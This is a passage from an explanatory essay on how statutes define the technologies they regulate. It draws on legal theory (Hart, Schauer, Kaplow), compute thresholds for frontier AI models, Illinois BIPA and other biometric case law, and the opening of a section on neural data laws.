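# How technology laws define what they regulate: biometric identifiers, neural data and frontier AI models

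## What a legal definition of a technology has to do

Statutes that regulate a technology usually define it near the start, and their duties bind a company only if the company, its product or its data falls within the definitions. Since the 2000s, legislatures in the United States and Europe have written such definitions for three categories that older law mostly did not address. Biometric identifiers are measurements of the body, such as a fingerprint or a scan of face geometry. Neural data is information generated by measuring the activity of the nervous system. Frontier AI models are the general-purpose AI models that a given law places in its top tier, and the laws differ on how to identify them. A statute's regulated object is whatever its definitions bring under its duties, whether a thing, a kind of data or an actor.

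Under a legal definition, each case is either covered or not. The risk that prompted the legislation usually comes in degrees, is hard to observe, and lies largely in the future. Drafters therefore define the regulated object by something they can observe, which leads to two kinds of error. An over-inclusive definition covers cases that do not pose the risk, and an under-inclusive one misses cases that do. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, describes over-inclusion in frontier AI law as a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and adds that it weakens a regime meant for exceptional cases. Disputes over definitions are hard to settle partly because over-inclusion burdens developers, while under-inclusion leaves the public exposed to risks the law was meant to address.

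### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in legal philosophy is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, which H.L.A. Hart imagined in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule clearly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, or nobody could use it to communicate a rule. Around that core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the ordinary car and lack others. Logic cannot settle these cases, so someone has to decide them and answer for the decision. Hart expected new ones to keep arising because people keep inventing things.

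Hart later called this feature of rules "open texture". In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he gave two reasons why more careful drafting will not remove it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. A town council that bans vehicles from its park has decided that quiet matters more than motorists' convenience, but it has not considered a child's electric toy car. Whoever rules on whether the toy is a "vehicle" must decide for the first time how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. A drafter can try to avoid this by fixing a strict set of features in advance, but Hart objected that this settles future questions "in the dark" and covers cases that everyone would have wanted to exclude.

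The legal theorist Frederick Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, distinguishes open texture from vagueness. A rule that drivers must use their lights after dark is vague about dusk, and this is obvious when the rule passes. Open texture is the potential of even a precise word to become vague when something unexpected appears. Schauer borrows the philosopher J.L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A drafter can resolve the vagueness about dusk by naming a time, but can provide for unforeseen cases only by giving someone the power to deal with them when they arise.

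Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his example from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the appeal of a man convicted of moving a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The federal theft statute of 1919 defined "motor vehicle" by a list (automobile, truck, wagon, motorcycle) that ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane propels itself and does not run on rails, but the Court reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that in everyday speech "vehicle" brings to mind a thing moving on land, and that a criminal law should give fair warning in words that ordinary people understand. Airplanes were well known in 1919, so Congress could have foreseen the problem, but its reports and debates never mentioned them.

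### Why rules misfire

Even if a legislature could foresee everything, its rules would still give wrong answers in some cases. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991) attributes this to the nature of a rule, which is a generalization with a justification behind it. For example, a minimum driving age of sixteen is based on the idea that only responsible people should drive, but age predicts responsibility only on average. The rule therefore bars careful fifteen-year-olds from driving and allows reckless forty-year-olds to drive. Age here is a proxy, a measurable feature that a law uses in place of the risk the legislature wants to address.

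On Schauer's account, the generalization becomes a rule when officials entrench it, meaning that they follow it even where it gives the wrong result. An officer who let through every fifteen-year-old who drove well would be using the age limit as a rule of thumb and judging each driver on the merits, which Schauer calls particularistic decision-making. He presents this and rule-following as ends of a continuum, and he does not think law has to sit at either one. Wrong results therefore come with having a rule. In the later article he gives a reason for tolerating them, which is that doing so keeps judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting a rule to reach what they believe, perhaps mistakenly, is the best outcome.

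Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought that this gave the words too much weight. He imagined some patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. Schauer replies that the example is puzzling only because the truck is a vehicle, and that a bed of poppies would have raised no such puzzle. The words have a meaning apart from the rule's purpose, and sometimes that meaning gives a silly answer. The remaining question is who, if anyone, has the authority to correct it.

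A definition that is too wide may be easier to correct than one that is too narrow. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, while using the sign to turn away bears and pigs broadens it. Broadening it looks like a larger assertion of authority, though Schauer warns that this impression depends on which official mistakes one fears more. In *McBoyle*, Holmes refused to broaden the statute to cover aircraft "simply because it may seem to us that a similar policy applies". That was a criminal case, where courts have special reason to be strict, but a drafter would still be unwise to count on a judge to fill a gap.

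### What rules and standards cost

A legislature can also leave courts to decide exactly where the line falls. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule. Montana for a time used a standard instead, requiring drivers only to be "reasonable and prudent", but the state's supreme court struck it down in 1998. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compares the work each approach requires and when that work is done. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to decide their content beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to predict what a court will hold, and the court has to work out the content afterward. People are also more likely to behave as a law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

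The choice between a rule and a standard depends heavily on how often the law will be applied. A legislature has to write a rule only once, and the rule saves a little effort each time someone applies it, so rules suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way. Thousands of employers scan fingerprints at a time clock, which makes that practice a good candidate for a rule. The case for a rule is weaker for the developers of the largest AI models, who are few and can afford lawyers. But a standard gets its detailed content only after someone has acted, which is a serious drawback where the feared harm is severe and irreversible.

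Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A rule can have forty exceptions, and a standard can be as short as "drive reasonably."

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

Legal definitions of AI models use engineering terms. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training means using data to adjust the parameters until the outputs improve. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

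Training consists of arithmetic, and a FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of it, such as one multiplication. Engineers sometimes use nearly the same abbreviation for a speed, operations per second, but in AI statutes the figure is a count. Training compute is the total count for a model. For a typical language model, a common estimate is six operations for each parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

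training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text would thus take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers can keep changing what a model does after the main training run. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it gains similar abilities. Inference is running the trained model to get answers. Using more computation for inference can improve the answers without adding to training compute, so a law that counts only training compute does not capture that improvement.

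A model is also different from a system, which is a product built around one or more models, such as a chatbot with its interface and filters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to model providers and system providers, which causes practical problems where the line between models and systems is unclear. The paper also notes that the word "model" fits badly, since a large language model is not obviously a model *of* anything.

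### Six kinds of test

No single definition of AI is correct for every law. Aspen Digital's handbook for people who draft and interpret such laws treats definitions as choices that depend on context and shape scope and enforcement. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), on frontier AI, similarly says that a policy against algorithmic discrimination needs different criteria for inclusion from other AI policies because it concerns different systems and actors. Biometric, neural and AI laws mostly use six kinds of test to define what they cover.

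| Test | A line of statute | Easy to check | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy act of 2008: "a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry" | Whether the item is on the list | Where each listed term ends |
| Source of the data | California's privacy act, on neural data: "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" | Which sensor produced the data | Whether a signal counts as nervous system activity |
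| Purpose of use | EU General Data Protection Regulation, on biometric data: "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" | What the company has declared | What the company really intends |
| Quantity of input | California's 2025 frontier AI act: computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Whether the total passes the number | Which operations belong in the total |
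| Ability | EU AI Act: capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models | A score, once there is an agreed test | Which test, and how hard to push the model |
| Identity or size of the actor | California's 2025 act, on large frontier developers: annual gross revenues above $500 million | Audited accounts | Which affiliates to count |

A legal definition can cover data based on its source or its purpose, and the two tests can give opposite results for the same data. If a headset records brain signals only to adjust its own volume, a source test covers the recording, but a test that requires the purpose of identifying someone does not. Under a purpose test, the law can also cover a file when one company holds it but not when another does, because their purposes differ.

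A test of ability addresses the risk more directly than a test of quantity does. Legislators count training operations because models trained with more of them have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the count before training starts. An ability test needs a finished or nearly finished model and an evaluation that everyone accepts. The EU wording compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the threshold rises as the field advances. The Center for Data Innovation likes it for that reason, but it also makes one developer's legal position depend on what its rivals have built.

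Real statutes mix these tests. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists technical inputs, capability metrics and deployment context among the elements a drafter might combine. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper draws a broader distinction between regulating models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, and regulating uses, for which it gives the example of a bill numbered HB 1709.

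### Four questions for any definition

Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) draws six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law. A definition must not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, must be precise and understandable, and should be practicable and flexible. Four questions are more convenient for comparing statutes: does the definition match the risk, can a party avoid it, can a party know in advance whether it is covered, and can anyone update the definition?

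How well a definition tracks the risk depends on how many errors of each kind it makes and how serious they are. A definition may track the risk well in its first year and badly in its fifth if the proxy becomes less closely related to the risk.

Schuett's table has no separate entry for avoidance, but it should have one. A fifteen-year-old cannot change their age, but a developer can change how it trains a model, and a company can change which sensor it uses or what purpose it declares. When a party can easily alter the proxy and keep the risky activity, the definition gives it a reason to do so, and the cases it misses are no longer random.

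A legal definition should let people know in advance whether the law applies to them, which is the fair warning that Holmes wanted in *McBoyle*. This requirement has legal force in both the EU and the United States. Schuett ties precision to the EU principle of legal certainty and to the American vagueness doctrine, under which courts strike down laws too unclear to follow. Definitions that use numbers or lists tend to give clearer warning than those based on a technology's abilities or purpose.

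Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes one way to keep a legal definition up to date. A legislature that cannot foresee the cases enacts a broad standard, such as a "safe system" of work, and leaves an expert body to specify what it means for each industry. That body can respond to an invention much faster than a legislature can, but the definition may change after the companies it regulates have made their plans.

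## Biometric identifiers: listed measurements and the question of identification

Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers in Illinois pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2008. It held thousands of prints together with their owners' financial details. Myers, in *The Death of Plain Meaning*, a student note from the University of Iowa, recounts that the company was looking to sell this data. The Illinois legislature responded that October with the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Legislators reasoned that people can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

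BIPA applies to private companies and not to state or local government. A company must publish a schedule for destroying biometric data, get written consent before collecting or disclosing any, store it with reasonable care, and never sell it. People whose data a company mishandles can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation, or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. For years nobody sued, and in 2015 a federal judge remarked that he knew of no judicial interpretation of the Act. Ferrero writes in *Identifiable to Whom?*, a comment in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, that plaintiffs had filed several thousand suits by 2025. The outcome of many of these suits depends on a few lines of definitions in the Act.

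### The Illinois definitions

In section 10 of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*), a "biometric identifier" means a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of hand or face geometry. The wider term, "biometric information", means any information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however a company captured, converted or stored it. When a time clock scans a worker's fingerprint, the print is a biometric identifier, and the numerical code that the clock computes from it and checks each morning is biometric information. The same duties apply to both, so a company can't escape the Act by keeping the code and throwing away the print.

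The definition of biometric identifiers then excludes photographs, signatures, writing samples, tattoo descriptions, height, weight, hair color, donated organs and diagnostic images such as X-rays. It also excludes information from "a patient in a health care setting" and information collected for "health care treatment, payment, or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Biometric information does not include information "derived from items or procedures excluded" from that definition.

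Companies fight hard over this wording because the possible damages are so large. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an employer commits a new violation every time a worker scans a finger. Ferrero reports that White Castle, a fast-food chain, faced damages of up to $17 billion, about twenty-five times its annual revenue. The legislature amended the Act in August 2024 to allow one recovery per person, which cut the chain's potential damages to between $10 million and $50 million. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the amendment to cases already pending, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

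The median class in a consumer case against a digital company has 63,450 members, so a ruling that the company's data is a "biometric identifier" can still be worth more than $63 million, even with only one negligent violation per member.

### Definitions by list, by purpose and by function

The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* has almost the same list as BIPA, but uses "record" of hand or face geometry instead of "scan". The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.375 RCW Biometric Identifiers*, from 2017, has an open-ended description with examples, and limits it by how the company uses the data. Article 4(14) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data by what the data makes possible. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide to the regulation, divides the article's definition into four criteria, including "specific technical processing" that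 extracts information from the raw source.

| Law | What it covers | Does the data have to identify someone? | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, BIPA (2008) | A closed list, plus information based on a listed item | The text requires this only for "biometric information" | Excluded |
| Texas (in force since 2009) | A closed list | No, but see the AI exemption below | Not mentioned |
| Washington (2017) | Automatic measurements of "biological characteristics", with examples | Yes, it must be "used to identify a specific individual" | Excluded, along with "data generated therefrom" |
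| EU, GDPR Article 4(14) | Physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics after technical processing | Yes, it must "allow or confirm" unique identification | Covered only after such processing |

Suppose a gym stores a face template (a numerical record for recognizing a face) for every member but never matches anyone against the templates. Washington's definition does not cover the templates, because the gym does not use them to identify anybody, but the GDPR's definition does, because they would allow identification. The GDPR's purpose test comes later and determines whether the stricter rules for sensitive data apply.

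Texas's biometric law originally relied only on a list of identifiers. In January 2026, Texas added a purpose test for the AI industry: the law no longer applies to the training or development of AI systems unless somebody uses the system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual".

Nearly all the case law is from Illinois, where people whose faces have been scanned can sue and have a court test the statute's definitions. In Washington, only the attorney general can enforce the statute. In Texas, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

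### Scans made from photographs

Much face recognition starts from a photograph. BIPA excludes photographs but covers scans of face geometry, which raises the question of whether it covers a scan that software makes from a photograph.

*Rivera v. Google* (2017) was about Google Photos, which built a template of each face in the pictures that people uploaded. Google argued that because biometric information cannot come from anything on the excluded list, a biometric identifier should not be able to either. The federal district court in Chicago disagreed because the sentence about derived information appears only in the definition of "biometric information". The definition of "biometric identifier" does not require the company to scan a live person, so a face template made from a photograph is a scan of face geometry, however old the photograph is.

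The same court applied this reasoning in *Monroy v. Shutterfly* (2017), a case against a photo-sharing site. It let the suit proceed because data from a photograph could not be biometric information but could still be a biometric identifier. An Illinois state judge followed *Rivera* in 2021 in a case against Clearview AI, a company that collects face photographs from social media and sells a search tool built on them.

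Myers thinks Google was right. The note concentrates on *Sosa v. Onfido* (2022), where an online marketplace used Onfido's software to check its users' identities. A user uploaded a driver's license and a selfie, and the software computed a "faceprint" from each and scored their similarity. The court agreed with Onfido that photographs are not identifiers and that information from them is not biometric information. It then held that the faceprint was plausibly itself a scan of face geometry. Myers thinks the court should have stopped before that step, because the exclusion was plain and a court has to enforce plain words even when the result is unattractive.

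The courts' reading is more convincing. Myers's reading requires moving a limit from one definition into another. The note also reports that, as of 2001, most face-geometry scans were made from photographs and not in real time, which counts against its reading. If BIPA excluded every such scan, "face geometry" would have covered little of the face recognition in use when the legislature chose the term. The photograph exclusion still has an effect under the courts' reading, because it keeps an ordinary photo album, or a guess at someone's age from a portrait, outside the Act.

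Washington's statute excludes photographs and audio recordings along with "data generated therefrom," so it does not cover a faceprint made from a photograph. It also does not cover a voiceprint that software makes from an audio recording, which is how software usually makes one, even though the statute lists voiceprints among its examples of biometric identifiers.

Myers would settle the matter by having Illinois add to its definitions any photograph with "the ability to generate" biometric data. That would be a mistake, because practically every clear portrait has that ability, and anyone who runs a school yearbook or a newspaper archive would need written consent from everyone pictured. The GDPR handles this better. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, explains in *Biometric recognition* that a digital photograph showing someone's features is not yet biometric data, and may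 become so only after further technical steps.

### Whether an identifier has to identify

To place dog ears on a user's head, a phone filter may measure where the eyes and nose are without being able to identify the user. If that measurement is a "scan of face geometry", the company needs written consent, unless the word "identifier" means that the data must also be capable of identifying a person.

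The leading decision is by Judge Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The argument that he accepted runs as follows:

1. BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", and in ordinary English an identifier is something that identifies.
2. The ordinary meaning of a defined term can limit its definition, particularly when the definition would otherwise reach much further than the term suggests.
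3. The items on BIPA's list have a common feature, which is that each is unique to one person and so can identify that person.
4. Two neighboring definitions, of "biometric information" and "confidential and sensitive information", both depend on identifying someone, and courts should read a statute as a whole.
5. The list is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A face scan that cannot identify anyone is not a biometric identifier.

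Nelson relied on *Bond v. United States* (2014) for the second step. In that case, a woman spread chemicals on a car door, a mailbox and a doorknob to give her husband's mistress a rash. The statutory definition of "chemical weapon" included toxic chemicals, but the U.S. Supreme Court declined to call her conduct chemical warfare.

Clayton Zellmer, the plaintiff, started from the same page of the statute:

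1. Section 10 provides that "biometric identifier" *means* the listed items, and such a definition replaces the dictionary.
2. The legislature knew how to require identification, because it put "used to identify an individual" into the very next definition.
3. Courts presume that a difference in wording between neighboring provisions is deliberate.
4. A scan of face geometry is therefore an identifier whether or not it can identify anyone.

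Zellmer's argument is the stronger reading of the text. Nelson objected that it would leave the word "identifier" in the Act without effect, but a definition that begins with "means" normally replaces a word's ordinary meaning. Some federal judges in Illinois have agreed with Zellmer. In *Konow v. Brink's* (2024), Chief Judge Pallmeyer found no support in BIPA's plain language for requiring unique identification.

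The Ninth Circuit also relied on consequences, which is hard to reconcile with another part of its opinion. The trial judge had ruled for Meta, reasoning that a company cannot possibly get consent from strangers in other people's photos. Nelson rejected this, quoting the Illinois rule that courts apply clear language "even though the consequences may be harsh, unjust, absurd or unwise". A few pages later he supported his own reading by noting that Meta would otherwise have to abandon key services or risk perpetual liability. Goldman points out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, a post on a technology law blog, that the panel had just told the trial judge to ignore these same considerations.

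Still, there is good reason for some identification requirement. Under Zellmer's reading, software that only locates a face triggers the same duties as software that recognizes one, but the Illinois legislature worried in 2008 that a permanent identifier could be compromised. Washington's legislature wrote the requirement into its definition, as Colorado's later did for neural data, while in Illinois judges are adding it through their rulings.

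### Passport photos, face signatures and image hashes

Once a court requires identification, the outcome depends on technical facts that BIPA does not mention. In *Daichendt v. CVS Pharmacy* (2022), customers who had their passport photos taken at a drugstore claimed that the photo system scanned their face geometry. The court dismissed their first complaint because it did not allege that CVS had a name or address to go with each scan. Their second complaint described the same scan but added that they had typed their names, email addresses and phone numbers into a terminal in the store beforehand, and the court found this sufficient.

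In June 2024, a federal court in Illinois decided *Martell v. X Corp.*, a case about PhotoDNA, a tool for finding copies of known images of child sexual abuse. The tool reduces each picture to a hash, a string of characters that serves as a signature for the file, and compares it with the hashes of known images. The plaintiff had uploaded a photo of himself and argued that the hash was a scan of his face. The court dismissed the claim because checking whether two images are the same does not imply any use of face geometry. This is the easiest of these cases, since PhotoDNA can produce a hash for any picture, including one without a face.

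Four days later the Ninth Circuit decided *Zellmer*. Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature processed each picture in four stages:

- It detected any faces and cropped them.
- It aligned each face by centering and scaling it.
- It computed a "face signature", a string of numbers representing that image of the face.
- It compared the signature with stored face templates, and deleted the signature at once.

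Facebook made templates only for its users, and compared a new face signature only with the templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition. It therefore had no template that could match Zellmer, who did not use Facebook.

A product manager at Facebook declared that the numbers in a face signature did not correspond to eyes, noses or the distances between them, and that nobody could reverse-engineer them. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict his age and gender. The court answered that knowing a person's gender only halves the pool of candidates, and that the software had matched Zellmer to a woman. It concluded that face signatures cannot identify anyone and so are not biometric identifiers.

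This reasoning overlooks that whether a signature can identify someone depends on the database it is compared with. Facebook computed signatures in the same way for users and non-users, and it could suggest a user's name by comparing a signature with the template it had on file. Recognition works by comparing two strings of numbers, so it matters little that nobody can turn those numbers back into a face. Goldman makes the related objection that companies routinely combine datasets, and that Facebook could connect a non-user's signature with the caption under the photo. Very little data will qualify if it has to identify a person entirely by itself.

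The speed of deletion gave Meta a better defense. Each signature existed for a fraction of a second, so a leak or sale was very unlikely, and the panel could have held that Meta never "collected" it. The panel left that question open in a footnote.

### Who has to be able to identify

*Zellmer* also left open whether the company itself must be able to identify the person, or whether it is enough that somebody could. Ferrero finds that the lower courts citing the decision in the following months all required that the company be able to do so. In *Tibbs v. Arlo Technologies* (2024), delivery drivers sued a maker of home security cameras over scans of their faces and hands. Their claim survived because they alleged that Arlo could identify people from the scans. In *Hartman v. Meta* (2024), about face filters, the claim survived because users had given Meta usernames and, for the children's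 version, the children's names. In *G.T. v. Samsung* (2024), the court dismissed a claim over a photo app whose users had given Samsung no such information.

Ferrero argues that this is too narrow and proposes a two-step test. The data must be a listed item, and it must be possible to link it to one specific person, not just to an age group or a gender. BIPA then covers it no matter who can make the link. Otherwise a company could scan the faces of millions of strangers and pass the scans to a data broker who knows their names. In a pending suit with some of these features, the plaintiffs say that the photo-sharing site Photobucket sold pictures to companies developing AI. The plaintiffs include people who appear in the pictures but never had an account.

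Ferrero's rule suits the Act's purpose better, because the harm from a leaked template occurs wherever the template ends up. But someone with enough labeled photographs could use almost any accurate face template to identify a person, so the second step would rarely exempt a company. A company that scans strangers also often has no practical way to ask them for written consent, which Ferrero concedes is infeasible if not impossible.

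The Seventh Circuit's most recent rulings have shifted the focus of the argument. In August 2026, the court affirmed the dismissal of *G.T. v. Samsung* because the plaintiffs had not shown that Samsung controlled the data, and supplying the phone and the software was not enough. The opinion (FindLaw, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*) describes a gallery app that groups pictures of the same person by "unique facial geometry" on the user's own device. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit holds that BIPA does not reach biometric data* (2026) explains that the court read a requirement of control into each of the Act's operative terms, "possession", "collect", "capture" and "obtain".

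Apple's Photos app represents each face as 128 numbers. On September 30, 2026, a federal judge in southern Illinois held that encrypted data in Apple's cloud still counts as Apple's. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that the judge decertified one of three classes of plaintiffs. *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026) describes the ruling as largely a defeat for the company. An earlier decision about the same app, *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), rejected Apple's argument that face scans are identifiers only if the company uses them to identify people.

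How a company stores data can now matter as much as what kind of measurement it takes. The Illinois Supreme Court has not yet decided whether a measurement must identify a person to count as a biometric identifier, and only that court or the legislature can settle the question definitively.

### The health care exclusion

The Illinois Supreme Court ruled on the health care exclusion in *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023). Nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to access medications sued because nobody had asked for their consent. They argued that the exclusion covered only patient data, because information "under" HIPAA should mean information that HIPAA protects, and HIPAA protects patient data.

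The court focused on the word "or", which separates two categories of excluded information. The first is information from a particular source, a patient in a health care setting. The second is information for a particular purpose, and the word "patient" does not appear in that part of the exclusion. The court took "under" to mean that HIPAA supplies the definitions of treatment, payment and operations, which describe what the provider does. A nurse's fingerprint used to open a medicine cabinet therefore fell outside BIPA. Ferrero cites an estimate that about 10% of the Illinois workforce lost protection.

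This reading is grammatically defensible, but it fits the Act's purpose badly. A nurse's fingerprint is as permanent as a warehouse worker's, and a thief can misuse it in the same ways. HIPAA does not fill the gap because it protects patients.

Sellers of eyewear then tried to use the exclusion too. In *Marino v. Gunnar Optiks LLC* (Justice Mikva, 2024), the online glasses seller Gunnar argued that anything collected by its "virtual try-on" software, which shows customers the glasses on their own faces, was health care information. The Seventh Circuit considered the same software in *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks* (July 2026, available from FindLaw). It reasoned that information is "under" HIPAA only if the company collecting it complies with HIPAA, and that nothing in the complaint showed that Gunnar did. *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, by the law firm Quarles, describes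 the decision as narrowing the exclusion. The decision is compatible with *Mosby*, because hospitals must follow HIPAA anyway, but it means that selling eyewear is not enough to qualify for the exclusion.

### Try-on tools, drivers, gait and cloned voices

Virtual try-on is a hard case even without the health care question, because the software has to locate a customer's eyes and ears but does not have to identify the customer. Under the narrow reading of *Zellmer*, a cosmetics brand with anonymous visitors has a good defense, while a retailer whose customers are logged in has a weaker one. In December 2025 the Seventh Circuit let a suit over Amazon's try-on tool proceed as a class action, without deciding whether Amazon broke the law. The class has hundreds of thousands of members, according to *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (Maatman and Zmick, 2025).

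Cameras that watch drivers are harder to classify. In *Perry v. Omnitracs*, truck drivers sued over a system that detected drowsiness, phone use, smoking and unfastened seatbelts. They dropped the suit in February 2025, before any ruling on the merits. Ferrero thinks BIPA would not have applied, because the software recognized behavior and not people. But Myers describes a similar system that also assesses a driver's identity, along with alertness, posture and general health. It is made by the Swedish company Smart Eye and is in more than three million cars. A 2025 bill in the Illinois Senate would have exempted vehicle safety technology altogether.

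Control over the data also matters. Bott (2026) reports in *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* that a Seventh Circuit panel in February 2026 doubted whether Hyundai had any control over data from the cameras in its cars. One judge suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to answer the question.

Driver monitoring can also cause harm that a test based on identification does not cover. Research that Myers cites suggests that eye movements can reveal depression, chronic pain, drug use and personality traits. An employer or insurer who already knows the driver's name doesn't need the camera to identify them, but could use it to learn these more intimate details. A record of where someone looked is also not obviously a "retina or iris scan". The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem, because *Recital 14* states that biometric data can be used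 to categorize people and recognize their emotions, as well as to identify them.

Gait is not on the Illinois or Texas list, so neither statute would treat a gait measurement as a biometric identifier, even if a system could use it to recognize people with perfect accuracy. Washington's reference to "other unique biological patterns or characteristics" might include gait, but its exclusion of data from video would remove most gait data. The GDPR fits gait best of the four laws because it includes behavioral characteristics, and the ICO lists both gait and gaze analysis as forms of biometric recognition.

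Voice cloning raises a different problem. BIPA covers a "voiceprint" but does not define it. The term usually means a set of measurements for recognizing a speaker, not a plain recording. A cloning system may compute something very similar to imitate the speaker, and a court could reasonably call it a voiceprint if it is distinctive enough to identify the person. Washington's statute would not cover it because the system learns from recordings. In Texas, the 2026 exemption would probably apply, since imitating somebody is not "uniquely identifying" them. Voice cloning harms people by impersonating them, which drafters who built their definitions around identification did not have in mind.

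Even ordinary voice recognition can fall outside BIPA for reasons unrelated to voices. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a contractor supplying voice-ID technology to a financial planning institution was exempt from BIPA (Illinois State Bar Association, *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc*, 2026).

### What the closed list gained and what it cost

The main benefit of BIPA's list is that it gives notice of what the Act covers. An employer who buys a fingerprint time clock can read one line and know that the Act applies. According to a count cited by Ferrero, disputes between workers and employers over such clocks make up 88% of BIPA cases, and in almost all of them the employer can obviously identify the worker. Courts spend much of their attention on arguments about face signatures and try-on tools, but these are borderline cases.

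The list's wording has also stayed the same since the Illinois General Assembly passed the original Act in 2008, years before phones could recognize faces. It has lasted partly because it names what a company measures, not the device it uses, so the court in *Rivera* could apply it to a cloud photo service without stretching its meaning very far. Legislators elsewhere have found it easy to copy. In 2023 they proposed twenty-two bills on biometric privacy or facial information, and about half closely followed BIPA.

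The word "geometry" in the list may not last as well. It suited software that measured the distance between the eyes, but newer systems often learn their own numerical description of a face, in which no single number represents the width of a nose. The Ninth Circuit counted this in Meta's favor. If other courts decide that such descriptions contain no geometry, the Act could cover older, cruder methods but not the most accurate face recognition.

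The list also creates uncertainty for companies. Because it contains no express identification requirement, they cannot be sure that harmless features are lawful, and the damages are too high to risk. Ferrero notes that Meta withdrew some augmented-reality features in Illinois and Texas after privacy suits. Judges have since eased the problem by narrowing the definition, but they are as unlikely to widen it as Holmes was to widen the statute in *McBoyle*. A court could hardly read "fingerprint" to include gait, and BIPA gives no agency the power to add gait to the list.

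## Neural data: definition by where a signal comes from

State laws on neural data name the part of the body that the signal comes from, whereas BIPA lists measurements. Colorado enacted the first of these laws in April 2024, and California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont followed. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted those five states when a Delaware bill was awaiting the governor's signature. The governor signed it in September 2026.

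Legislators were reacting to devices that people can buy without seeing a doctor. HIPAA protects a brain scan in a hospital's files but usually not what a meditation headband records at home. Of the six states, all but California generally require a company to get a customer's consent before it processes neural data. Whether a company needs consent can therefore depend on whether its sensor produces neural data.

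### Nerves and sensors

The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord. The peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves that connects them to the rest of the body, carrying instructions to muscles and organs and bringing sensations back. People control some of this activity deliberately, as when they move a hand. The autonomic part adjusts heart rate, digestion and pupil size without conscious control.

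Consumer devices differ in how directly they measure nerve cell activity. An electroencephalography (EEG) headband has electrodes that detect small voltages on the scalp, which large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. Software then turns the voltages into a score for focus or calm. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures brain activity less directly, by shining light through the skull to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying, because active brain tissue draws more blood.

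Some wristbands let the wearer control a computer with slight finger movements. They use electromyography (EMG) to record the electrical activity that nerves trigger in the forearm muscles. A smartwatch usually measures heart rate by shining light into the wrist and timing the pulses of blood. Eye trackers, keyboards and cameras record only outward behavior.

The category is hard to define because all of these signals depend on the nervous system in some way. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025), an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that moving a computer mouse might technically produce neural data under some definitions.

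### The statutory wording

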